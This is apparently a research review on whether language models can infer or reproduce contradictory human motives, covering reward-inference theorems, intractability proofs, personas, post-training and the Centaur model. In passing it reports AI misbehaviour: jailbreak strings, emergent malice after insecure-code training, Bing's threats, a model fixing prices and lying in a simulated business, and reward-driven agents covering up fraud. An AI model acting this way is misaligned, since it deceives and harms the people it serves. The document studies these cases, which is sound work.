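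A sensible explanation of the dieter's behavior is probably longer. The dieter might want to lose weight, also like cake, and give in more easily when tired or in company, and the explanation would have to specify how strong each of these tendencies is. Real biases are detailed. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the sensible explanation were short, reversing both the wants and the planner would give another explanation that is about as short and fits equally well.

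The argument relies on program length, which depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, because nobody has formally defined "sensible". But the reversed explanation remains a problem in any ordinary language, even if we count a program's running time as well as its length.

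The theorem makes contradictory motives especially hard to infer from behaviour. The formalism gives each person a single reward function, so an observer has to decide whether the dieter's liking for cake belongs in it or is a flaw in the planner. The worker's silence could likewise come from valuing loyalty, or from valuing fairness but being too frightened to act on it. Behaviour alone doesn't show which motive is a want and which is a weakness, so the observer has to make that judgement about the person.

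### Adding what behaviour does not supply

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless, but they say an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot provide these assumptions.

One option is to assume that people have a particular bias. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer an agent's preferences and biases together. They consider biases such as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of a delayed benefit by one plus a multiple of the delay. Suppose a dieter will be offered cake at a party. Eating it is worth 4, declining it is worth 10 but the benefit comes two days later, and the multiple is one per day. When the cake is on the table, the dieter values eating it at 4 and declining it at 3.3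 (10 ÷ 3). Three days before the party, the dieter values eating it at 1 (4 ÷ 4) and declining it at 1.7 (10 ÷ 6). A dieter who asks the host not to serve cake, then eats it when it appears, fits this pattern. A program that assumes the pattern can infer that the dieter cares about both things, and roughly how much. The program will be wrong if the dieter simply changed their mind.

Another option is to learn the bias from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) built a program that learned how a demonstrator plans. It inferred rewards better than a program with a wrong assumption about the bias, but this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with one that a network could learn. They recommended a middle ground between learning and assuming. Their method also needed an assumption. Armstrong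 and Mindermann note that an early version starts from a planner that is close to rational, apart from random error.

The assumptions may not have to be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, under certain conditions, small errors in the assumed model of a person do not cause large errors in the inferred reward. Biases can even be informative, as an example from *Human irrationality* (2021) shows. A rational walker avoids a hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so an observer can't tell which reward the walker prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals the preference. Both findings help an observer whose model of the person is already roughly right, but they don't rule out the perverse dieter, whose planner is the exact opposite of a rational one.

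In everyday life, hardly anyone would suspect the dieter of eating cake out of a perverse wish to avoid it. People constantly judge one another's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Some of these may be inherited. If Byrnes is right, for example, the worker understands the friend's fear partly through the worker's own fear. People also pass on many assumptions in words, as when a child hears that someone "didn't mean it" or "was only tired".

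Human writing is full of such verdicts, so a language model can learn how people usually divide an act into wants and weaknesses without inferring the division from behaviour. In practice this avoids much of the problem, but the model also learns the assumptions behind the verdicts, which are not very stable. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle, some changed their minds.

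Examining how someone reached a decision may reveal more about their motives than collecting further decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice has a very strong hand at poker and matches Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even better. These opposite motives lead to the same act, but Alice uses different evidence in each case. Someone who could read her algorithm could therefore identify her motive, provided they knew what each variable stood for. In a human, those variables are patterns in the brain, and present scans are too coarse to read them that way.

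Someone who only wants to predict the dieter can ignore all of this, because the observer in the theorem already does so perfectly. That leaves the question of whether a machine could learn to predict human behaviour that well.

### A proof that human behaviour is too hard to learn

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that an AI trained on human data could not reproduce the contradictions of human motivation. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation. They then imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free data about human behaviour and can use any learning method, present or future. They also assume that a suitable program exists, so she only has to find it.

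Each item of her data pairs a situation *s* with a behaviour *b*, both in the form of strings of 0s and 1s. The length of the situation string is *n*. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, such that for situations drawn from the data

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

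The program *A* must choose a humanlike behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are humanlike, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and *A* must exceed that rate by a small margin ε. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The learning method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success does not shrink faster than that either.

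Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For an input of *n* = 100 bits, *n*² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues show that Ingenia's problem is intractable by linking it to another, called Perfect-vs-Chance, that Shuichi Hirahara had proved intractable in 2022. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which.

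Suppose a tractable method for Ingenia's problem existed. Someone could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best program clearly beat chance, the labels would be predictable, and otherwise they would not. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which no tractable method can do. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any humanlike AI built in the near future will be a "decoy", wrong "in exponentially many situations" however impressive it seems.

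### Guerzhoy's objection

The argument is weak because it starts with a method that learns from human data and then applies it to arbitrary strings, which are quite different, as Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. A method that learns how people treat their friends might fail completely on Perfect-vs-Chance, and that would not be a contradiction. The proof does work if the method has to succeed on any data that a computer can efficiently generate, but then it shows only that no method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

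Guerzhoy uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the problem. The mathematics stays the same if photographs and labels replace situations and behaviours, so learning to label the photographs should be intractable, but neural networks had learned to do it by 2012. The same reasoning would rule out learning whether a picture is lighter or darker than medium grey, which is easy.

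This objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. It does not establish that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. Someone might still repair the proof by finding something in human behaviour that is provably hard to learn. For instance, people can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no program can predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy considers this case unnatural because the data omits what determines the behaviour. Bodily states may be a more natural case of the same kind. If the worker's choice depends on tiredness that nobody recorded, no amount of computing will recover it from the text. The obstacle in that case is missing information, which a record of the worker's sleep might supply.

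A repaired proof would also have to account for *inductive biases*, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at some patterns than at others. Early image networks succeeded partly because their design suited natural images. Children learn human behaviour from far less text than a language model needs, presumably partly because their genes prepare them for it. People may never find equally good biases for a machine, but no one has proved that they won't.

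The debate has changed little since then. Van Rooij has suggested that the proof's restriction to data a computer can efficiently generate matters. Guerzhoy answers that such data still includes strings humans would be unlikely to produce. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the proof, also published his objection in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest nevertheless restate the original conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*.

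Guerzhoy (2026) makes a further argument in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Claims of intractability usually depend on P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. But a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human language, so if that task is intractable, either the conjecture is false or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument is less persuasive than his first objection because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour. Evolution's single success is also weak evidence, for the reason Shulman and Bostrom gave.

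### Prediction, conduct and mechanism

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem weakens claims about the mechanism behind a model's behaviour. A model could predict the dieter perfectly, and choose cake at the same parties, but its behaviour wouldn't settle whether it has anything like the dieter's desires. The theorem weakens claims about how a model will act only where the model has no human example to follow. For example, no worker has ever been in the position of an accounting agent that runs as a thousand copies. In that position, an agent that values loyalty might act quite differently from one that values fairness but is too frightened to report wrongdoing, even if both had always kept silent in ordinary offices.

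Van Rooij and colleagues' proof covers only arbitrary data, so it gives no specific reason to doubt prediction, conduct or mechanism. If it applied to human data, it would cast doubt on all three, because a machine that had learned human motives would also behave in humanlike ways. Gaps in the record are a more practical obstacle. When tiredness and fear go unrecorded, a model is less able to predict what one worker will do on one day, though it may still predict the average of many workers quite well. The gaps matter more for mechanism, because a network given the worker's explanation but not their bodily state may learn to produce the explanation without anything that works like the fear behind it.

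## How training copies human motives into a model and then changes them

Developers pretrain a language model to predict what people write, without telling it to copy anyone's motives. The model can acquire motives such as loyalty or fairness at this stage only because they help it make those predictions.

### The next-word objective

The training program first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a passage, the network gives every possible token a probability of coming next. The program then adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce the *loss*:

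*L*(θ) = −Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁; θ).

Here *x*ₜ is the actual token at position *t*, *p* is the probability the network assigned to it given all the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all positions. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits. If the network assigned the correct token a probability of 1/2, the loss on that token is 1 bit; at 1/4, it is 2 bits.

Suppose the training text contains 100 stories in which a worker finds a friend's false invoices. In 60 of them the worker "told the manager nothing", and in 40 the worker "told the manager everything".

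| Probability of "nothing" | Probability of "everything" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.42 bits |
| 60% | 40% | 0.97 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits |

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the proportions in the text. Training therefore pushes the network to reproduce how often people write each choice, rather than to favour the right one or the most common one.

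The network can improve its predictions further by learning what the choice depends on. Suppose half the stories involve an old friend and half a recent one, and 80% of workers stay silent for an old friend, compared with 40% for a recent one. A network that uses the length of the friendship lowers its average loss from 0.97 bits to 0.85, without anyone having to label anything as loyalty.

### From observation to behaviour

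When someone hears a friend speak, their brain predicts the coming sounds. To say the same words, they have to send commands to the muscles of the throat and mouth, and there is no simple way to convert a predicted sound into those commands. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that a language model needs no such conversion, because a program picks each token according to the network's own predictions and adds it to the text. When the network learns to predict what people do, it therefore also learns to do it.

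People imitate one another too, but Byrnes thinks they do so because they want to. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A base model will continue a story about a loyal or a treacherous worker in character, without wanting to resemble either.

Byrnes concludes that humanlike desires "come along for the ride", since they underlie the behaviour that the network learns to produce. A discussion below a later essay, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), gives the example of a base model that may well continue "I'm cold" with a decision to put on a coat. The continuation is only text, but once a developer connects the model to tools that carry out what it writes, the same prediction can turn into goal-directed action.

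A person's wish for a coat grows out of an innate drive to stay warm, through experience of reward. Pretraining supplies neither the drive nor the experience. At most, it gives the model a tendency to act as someone with that wish would. The difference may show when circumstances change. In Byrnes's theory of the brain, a desire fades when the reward behind it stops. A model writing as the worker never had the reward, so the loyalty it expresses would fade only if fading were a likely continuation of the story.

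In a reply to a reader of Byrnes (2026), *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes suspects that language models have a further limit. They can imitate a man as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying some branch of mathematics, but they are bad at imitating the process of learning it, at least when the subject is missing from their training data. If motives work the same way, a model might copy the loyalty of an old friend without being able to become loyal to a new one. The extension to motives is a guess, and human writing contains many accounts of friendships growing.

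Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the word "imitator" and often compares a language model to an actress behind a mask, whose own aims may differ from her character's. Byrnes replies that this comparison depends on how people predict, since a person can expect one thing and then separately decide what to do about it. For the comparison to hold, the model must have wants of its own, which predicting text doesn't obviously require. This reply is convincing for a base model but less so after post-training, which rewards outputs for something other than being likely.

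### A mixture of people or a torn person

A model can match the proportions in the text without copying a contradiction. Suppose two populations of 100 people have chances to help a stranger. In the first, 50 people always help and 50 never do. In the second, everyone helps half the time, at random. A record of one choice per person would show about 50 people helping in either population. Telling the populations apart requires repeated choices from the same person.

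| Uncertainty | Fifty always help, fifty never do | All help half the time |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second choice by the same person | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both choices together | 1 bit | 2 bits |

In the first population, a person's first choice perfectly predicts their second, while in the second population it gives no information about it. A model trained on single choices, with nothing to link those made by the same person, will reach a loss of 1 bit per choice in either case. Neither a larger network nor more data of the same kind will make the two populations distinguishable to the model.

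Most real populations lie in between. If half the people help 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the uncertainty about a person's second choice, given the first, is 0.68 bits. As we see more of that person's choices, the uncertainty about the next one falls towards 0.47 bits, which remains because the person doesn't always choose the same way. Two choices per person are therefore enough to detect a difference between the populations, but measuring how consistent a particular person is takes many more.

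People can behave inconsistently without feeling any inner conflict. Someone who helps half the time may be torn, indifferent, or helpful only when well rested. To distinguish these cases, a model would need data on repeated choices by the same people as one circumstance changes at a time, such as the size of a theft, the length of a friendship, or how well the person slept. It would also help to know how long each person hesitated and whether they reversed the choice or regretted it, since an indifferent person has little to regret.

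Diaries and long novels contain some sequences of choices by the same person, while scattered forum posts contain very few. The best large collection of such sequences is probably Psych-201, which was assembled from psychology experiments and presented in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026). It has 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, or about 125 per person, and each record covers a participant's whole session in order. The experiments include moral dilemmas and economic games, though many of the others involve recognising words or learning which of several options pays best.

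A model that has learned only the mixture could still seem conflicted to an observer. If it is asked the same question in 100 separate conversations, it may help in 50 of them. But within each conversation, it would be writing as someone who had no doubts.

### Personas

To predict a long story well, a network has to keep track of who each character is and what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls these characters personas and describes a pretrained model as something like an author who can write many of them. Marks and his co-authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They credit the idea to others, among them the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022 and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023.

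One of their examples is close to the worker's case. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he wants it himself. David has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his ambitions, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Both motives belong to one character, so the story shows a torn person rather than a mixture. But it is a single passage, and a network could write it using separate influences for friendship and ambition, or just by following a familiar plot.

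According to the persona selection model, post-training picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example then works as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. This would explain why a model that researchers trained to write insecure computer code began to express a wish to harm people, though nothing in the code was about harming people. Someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more probable. Training on the same answers no longer had this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code, presumably because an obliging person would also write it on request.

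Studies of the networks' internal activity support this. Marks and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o that found an internal pattern that strongly controlled this broader misbehaviour and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Another study found that a direction in the network's activity that distinguishes the Assistant already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

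Models can also pick up human traits that make no sense for them. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the standard account of evolutionary mismatch and wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Although it has no appetite for sugar, it had picked up the human point of view along with the explanation.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. They describe an experiment that fits neither extreme neatly, in which the Assistant's preferences affected the text of a user's message. The message said that a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water, and broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet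 4.5 continued the message with "heads", the harmless task, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes close to equal probability.

If something outside the character can have preferences, a model could contain a conflict between the character and the network that produces it, which has no counterpart in human evolution. Other contradictions in a model's output have nothing to do with motives. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, worked out that it was, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the network was trying to combine two beliefs about the Assistant, that it answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and that it knows arithmetic. Anyone looking for evolved contradictions in a model has to rule out confusions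 like this first.

### Pope's case for similarity

Quintin Pope, who built shard theory with Alex Turner, thinks language models resemble people partly because the two learn in similar ways. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he argued that both learn mostly by prediction. A brain predicts what its senses will receive, and a language model predicts text. In his view, most of their abilities come from learning to predict, and a comparatively small amount of reward then directs those abilities. He has also argued that training models mostly on human writing increases the resemblance.

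Pope explains why the process matters by comparing two ways of copying a painting. A photograph will match the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but the painter's copy will also have brushstrokes and the smell of paint, which the photograph lacks. Pope says that when nobody can list everything that matters about human values, it is safer to repeat the process that forms them than to copy the features one can measure.

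The analogy is good, but it isn't clear that pretraining is the painter. Pope thinks it roughly is, because deep learning and the brain work alike. On Byrnes's account, pretraining looks more like the camera, since it reproduces what people write without the rewards that formed their motives. In the interview, Pope welcomed a method from Anthropic that mixes human preferences into pretraining from the start, because a brain receives reward throughout life. That would make training more like learning in the brain, but the reward would still come from people's ratings of text, not from anything like hunger or company.

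Another difficulty is how a model generalises to situations unlike its training data. Byrnes agrees that today's models are largely imitators, but lists several reasons for caution in *Foom & Doom 2*. Users find *jailbreaks*, prompts that make a model break its rules, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot made death threats in 2023. Much of the training data is fiction or raw data rather than a record of what people did. A reader of Byrnes's 2026 essay adds that human writing includes the notebooks of sociopaths and stories about aliens written to be strange, and that nobody can say what mixture of these further training might bring out.

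Some failures hardly look human. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and it is hard to imagine such strings persuading a person. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to bugs in the network that disrupt its portrayal of a character whose intentions are still humanlike. They may be right, but if every inhuman act can count as a failed attempt at a human one, very little could count against their theory. It would be more convincing if researchers could say beforehand which failures are bugs.

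Pope's argument makes it likely that a model will resemble people in the situations people write about, but it is much weaker for situations no person has faced.

### How post-training tilts the balance

A base model that reproduces the proportions in the stories will let the friend off 60% of the time. Most employers would not want to buy that, and post-training changes it. The most common methods make highly rated answers more likely while keeping the model close to where it began. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the formula for the best result such training can reach:

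new probability of *x* ∝ base probability of *x* × exp(*r*(*x*)/β).

Here *r*(*x*) is the reward for answer *x*, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose the base model reports the friend 40% of the time, and reporting earns a reward of 1 while silence earns 0. The new model then reports 64% of the time with β at 1, 83% with β at 0.5, and 97% with β at 0.25.

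Under the formula, the probability of silence never reaches zero, so the old behaviour remains possible, and a different prompt may well bring it back. But raters' preference for one side of a conflict can be enough to make the other side very rare. People probably approve of reporting theft more often than they would report a friend themselves. That might be why, in the experiment on relational dilemmas described earlier, models' answers about themselves favoured reporting the offender far more often than their predictions about people did. The experiment can't confirm this because it did not include base models.

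Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on 120 pairs of models from 23 families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The researchers gave each model the history of a game up to a human player's decision and recorded the probabilities it assigned to options such as "accept" and "reject". They used 10,050 human decisions from games of bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated cooperation, and determined which model's probabilities in each pair correlated better with the players' choices.

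| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In a matrix game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player picks one of two moves and a table gives the payoffs. The base models did better in 213 of 235 comparisons in the games with several rounds, but did worse in most of those in the one-shot games and the lotteries. The gap was also large. In bargaining, the typical difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. Telling the models to think of the player as selfish or emotional made little difference.

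The reversal even occurs within a single game. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model did better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model did better in 82 pairs and the post-trained model in 4. By then the players have a history with each other, and Shapira and colleagues think post-training suppresses reciprocity, retaliation and concern for reputation. This explanation is plausible, because if the training had simply damaged the models, they should have done worse everywhere. However, the study didn't measure those motives separately, and the human players were facing language models, though nobody had told them so for certain.

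This finding complicates the question of evolved contradictions. Post-trained models are bad at predicting the kind of person who has just been cheated and wants both to punish the other player and to keep the deal alive.

### Post-training on a larger scale

Binz and colleagues asked a similar question with their much larger and more varied collection. They compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, and measured how much probability each gave to the responses people actually made. They report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the data. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect.

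Post-training made the models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The effects were small, averaging 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. The models' top choice also matched people's less often after post-training. Overconfidence alone would not explain this, because a model that only favoured the same answer more strongly would keep the same top choice.

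The two studies reached opposite results on lotteries. Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models were better at predicting choices between gambles, while Binz and colleagues found them worse in every type of experiment, including risky choice. The difference may come from the data. Binz and colleagues used Psych-201, where the model's input includes everything the participant has done so far in the session, whereas Shapira and colleagues used separate lottery problems with averaged answers. If so, both results suggest that post-training does the most harm when a model has to follow one person over time, which is also when a person with conflicting motives differs from a mixture of different people. Nobody has tested this directly.

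Describing the participant to the model doesn't reverse the loss. When Binz and colleagues supplied each person's age, gender, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, where available, predictions for individuals barely changed (*d* between −0.02 and 0.02).

Post-training can also make a model more human. Centaur, which its developers trained further on people's choices, became better at predicting behavior in experiments it had not seen, with an average effect of 0.28. How post-training changes a model depends on what it rewards, and most developers want a good assistant rather than a faithful copy of the people who wrote the text.

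### How much comes from pretraining

Byrnes estimates that 99% of a current model's competent behaviour comes from imitating people and 1% from post-training. *Foom & Doom 2* explains the figure with numbers that Byrnes calls "somewhat-made-up". Before any training, a network might produce a particular difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on ratings to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30%.

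We can measure each step in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability. Pretraining contributes about 156 bits and everything afterwards about 8, so pretraining accounts for 95% of the total. *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* gives another invented example, with 322 bits against 10, or 97%. The exact percentage means little because it depends on how unlikely the untrained network is to produce the answer by chance. The figures illustrate the same intuition, that post-training mostly selects among things the model could already do.

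Some evidence supports this. Byrnes cites a study in which base models, given up to about a thousand attempts, could generally solve the same problems as models with further training. In another, the further training mainly taught a model when to use reasoning strategies it already had. Byrnes warns that these studies used older, open models, and also cites a study that reached the opposite conclusion. Marks and colleagues also mention small models that seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch after pretraining.

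A reader of the 2026 essay objected that most of what pretraining puts into a model is knowledge, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, and that this knowledge doesn't affect what the model will try to do. Goals and dispositions, the reader argued, may take up very few bits and still matter enormously. This seems to me the main objection for anyone interested in motives. Byrnes accepted much of it, but answered that pretraining also supplies goals, as in the example of the coat.

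Byrnes's own theory of the brain strengthens the objection. If a small part of the brain can steer a person, as he proposes, 10 bits out of 332 could presumably change a model's priorities a good deal.

### Rewards for verifiable tasks

Since about 2025, developers have put much more effort into *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), describes it as training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code puzzles. Models trained this way learn to break problems into steps and go back when a step fails.

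Human ratings and automatic checks have different effects on the motives a model has copied from people. A rater may mark down an answer for being cruel or dishonest, but a program that checks code tests only whether it passes. Suppose an accounting agent earns reward whenever the month's books balance. Training will strengthen whichever behavior balances them fastest, whether that is covering up a colleague's false invoices or reporting the colleague. The reward doesn't depend on loyalty or fairness, so nothing in this stage of training preserves either.

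Byrnes sorts a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds: niceness that stays nice, niceness that would turn to betrayal given the opportunity, and a remainder that is grumpy or incoherent. In human writing the first is much commoner than the second, because most people who act kindly are not plotting anything. Training on ratings removes much of the remainder but can't tell the other two apart, so their ratio stays about the same. Training on verifiable tasks selects for success by any means, and Byrnes expects it to increase the treacherous share. How fast this happens is unknown, and careful design might slow it down. (An agent trained by reward alone would never have had the human share to lose.)

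Evidence from 2026 partly supports this prediction. Binz and colleagues compared four generations of Qwen models and found that instruction training did increasing harm to the models' ability to predict people, rising from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people. So, at least in this family, models are gaining more of this ability from pretraining and losing more of it in post-training. The comparison can't show that verifiable rewards are responsible, because developers changed many other things between generations. Reasoning models lost more than instruction-trained ones, as Byrnes would expect, but the difference was small (0.14 against 0.11). Also, a model that has become worse at predicting people has not necessarily become more ruthless.

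Other observations count against a rapid loss. Models still write out their reasoning in mostly readable language. Byrnes takes this as a sign that imitation remains dominant, since checking only the final answer does nothing to keep the steps readable. Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they had not noticed the persona account becoming a worse guide to their models during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. They were reporting an impression rather than a measurement, and they think the account could become much less useful as training grows further.

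They also report that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to maximise profits in a simulated business, agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Byrnes might attribute this to training that rewards success by any means. But human traders also fix prices, and the model could have learned how from their emails and trial records. It would be more revealing to know whether the model ever gave up profit to help a seller it had long dealt with, as human traders sometimes do.

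## How well models predict human choices

Prediction is the easiest sense of "reproduce" to test, because researchers can compare a model's forecasts with what people did. Language models forecast the choices of groups quite well, but they are much worse at predicting how individuals differ. They can also predict a judgement correctly but misidentify the motives behind it.

### Centaur

The most extensive test is of Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues described in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. In many of the experiments people chose repeatedly between slot machines, while in others they picked lotteries, memorised letters or sorted objects. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model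 from Meta, to predict each choice from everything before it in the transcript. The training left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

Binz and colleagues trained the model on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on data from the rest. They scored it by its average loss, calculated as in pretraining but with natural logarithms. A loss of 0.44 means that the model typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, and a loss of 0.58 means about 56%. They also tested the model on experiments that differed from the training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar game with magic carpets, one added a third slot machine to a game with two, and one used logic questions, which the training data did not include.

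| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third slot machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur predicted choices better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had such a model to compare. That is impressive for a single system compared with specialized models, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to them. Namazova and colleagues point out that psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately. Here, each model had one group of settings for all participants, while Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from earlier in the session.

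*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* also reports good predictions in six other kinds of experiment, including economic games and the Moral Machine, in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare.

### The critics and a successor

Namazova and colleagues object that Centaur acts less like a person when it has to continue from its own choices, and their objection extends beyond the reversal game. In a related game, players know whether they have one free choice left or six. People explore more when they have six, because they can still use what they learn. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that the number of remaining choices did not affect Centaur the way it affects people. Both findings may be right, since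 a player can earn about as much as people do without changing strategy when they do.

The reversal game also produced an awkward result for the training method. Plain Llama predicted the choices less well than Centaur, but changed options in a more humanlike way when it played alone. The extra training apparently improved prediction and made conduct worse, at least in this game. (The choices to be predicted came from a simple learning program that imitates people.)

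Other critics, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, tested whether Centaur has human limits. Its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reports that it recalled more digits than people do and gave superhuman reaction times.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, tested whether Centaur follows the task it is given. In four experiments, they replaced the instructions with one to always choose J. Centaur mostly did not follow this instruction and still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still outperformed those models in two of the four experiments. They conclude that it relies on superficial patterns,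 such as people's tendency to repeat earlier choices.

The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do. If the transcript shows someone pressing other keys after being told to press J, a good model should predict that they will keep doing so. The result with choices alone is harder to dismiss, although Centaur did best when it had the full text. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that four tasks could not refute the whole approach but were enough "to shift the burden of proof".

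In a larger test, reported in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data, then tested eight of the models after removing parts of the transcripts from 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what participants had seen and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", the models did worse than guessing. Past choices alone are therefore not enough to predict the next one in most experiments, even if they were in two of Liu and Ding's.

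Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters, given enough added parameters to train, matched their 70-billion-parameter copy of Centaur at predicting new participants in familiar experiments. In 18 unfamiliar experiments, the larger models were clearly better, but only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best base model. So this training mostly teaches a model how people behave in particular kinds of experiment, none of which involves a worker whose friend steals.

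### Moral verdicts in changed words

Moral judgements are closer to the worker's problem. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The result raised hopes that models could replace participants in some studies. But the scenarios came from earlier psychological research, so they, or sentences much like them, could have been in the model's training data.

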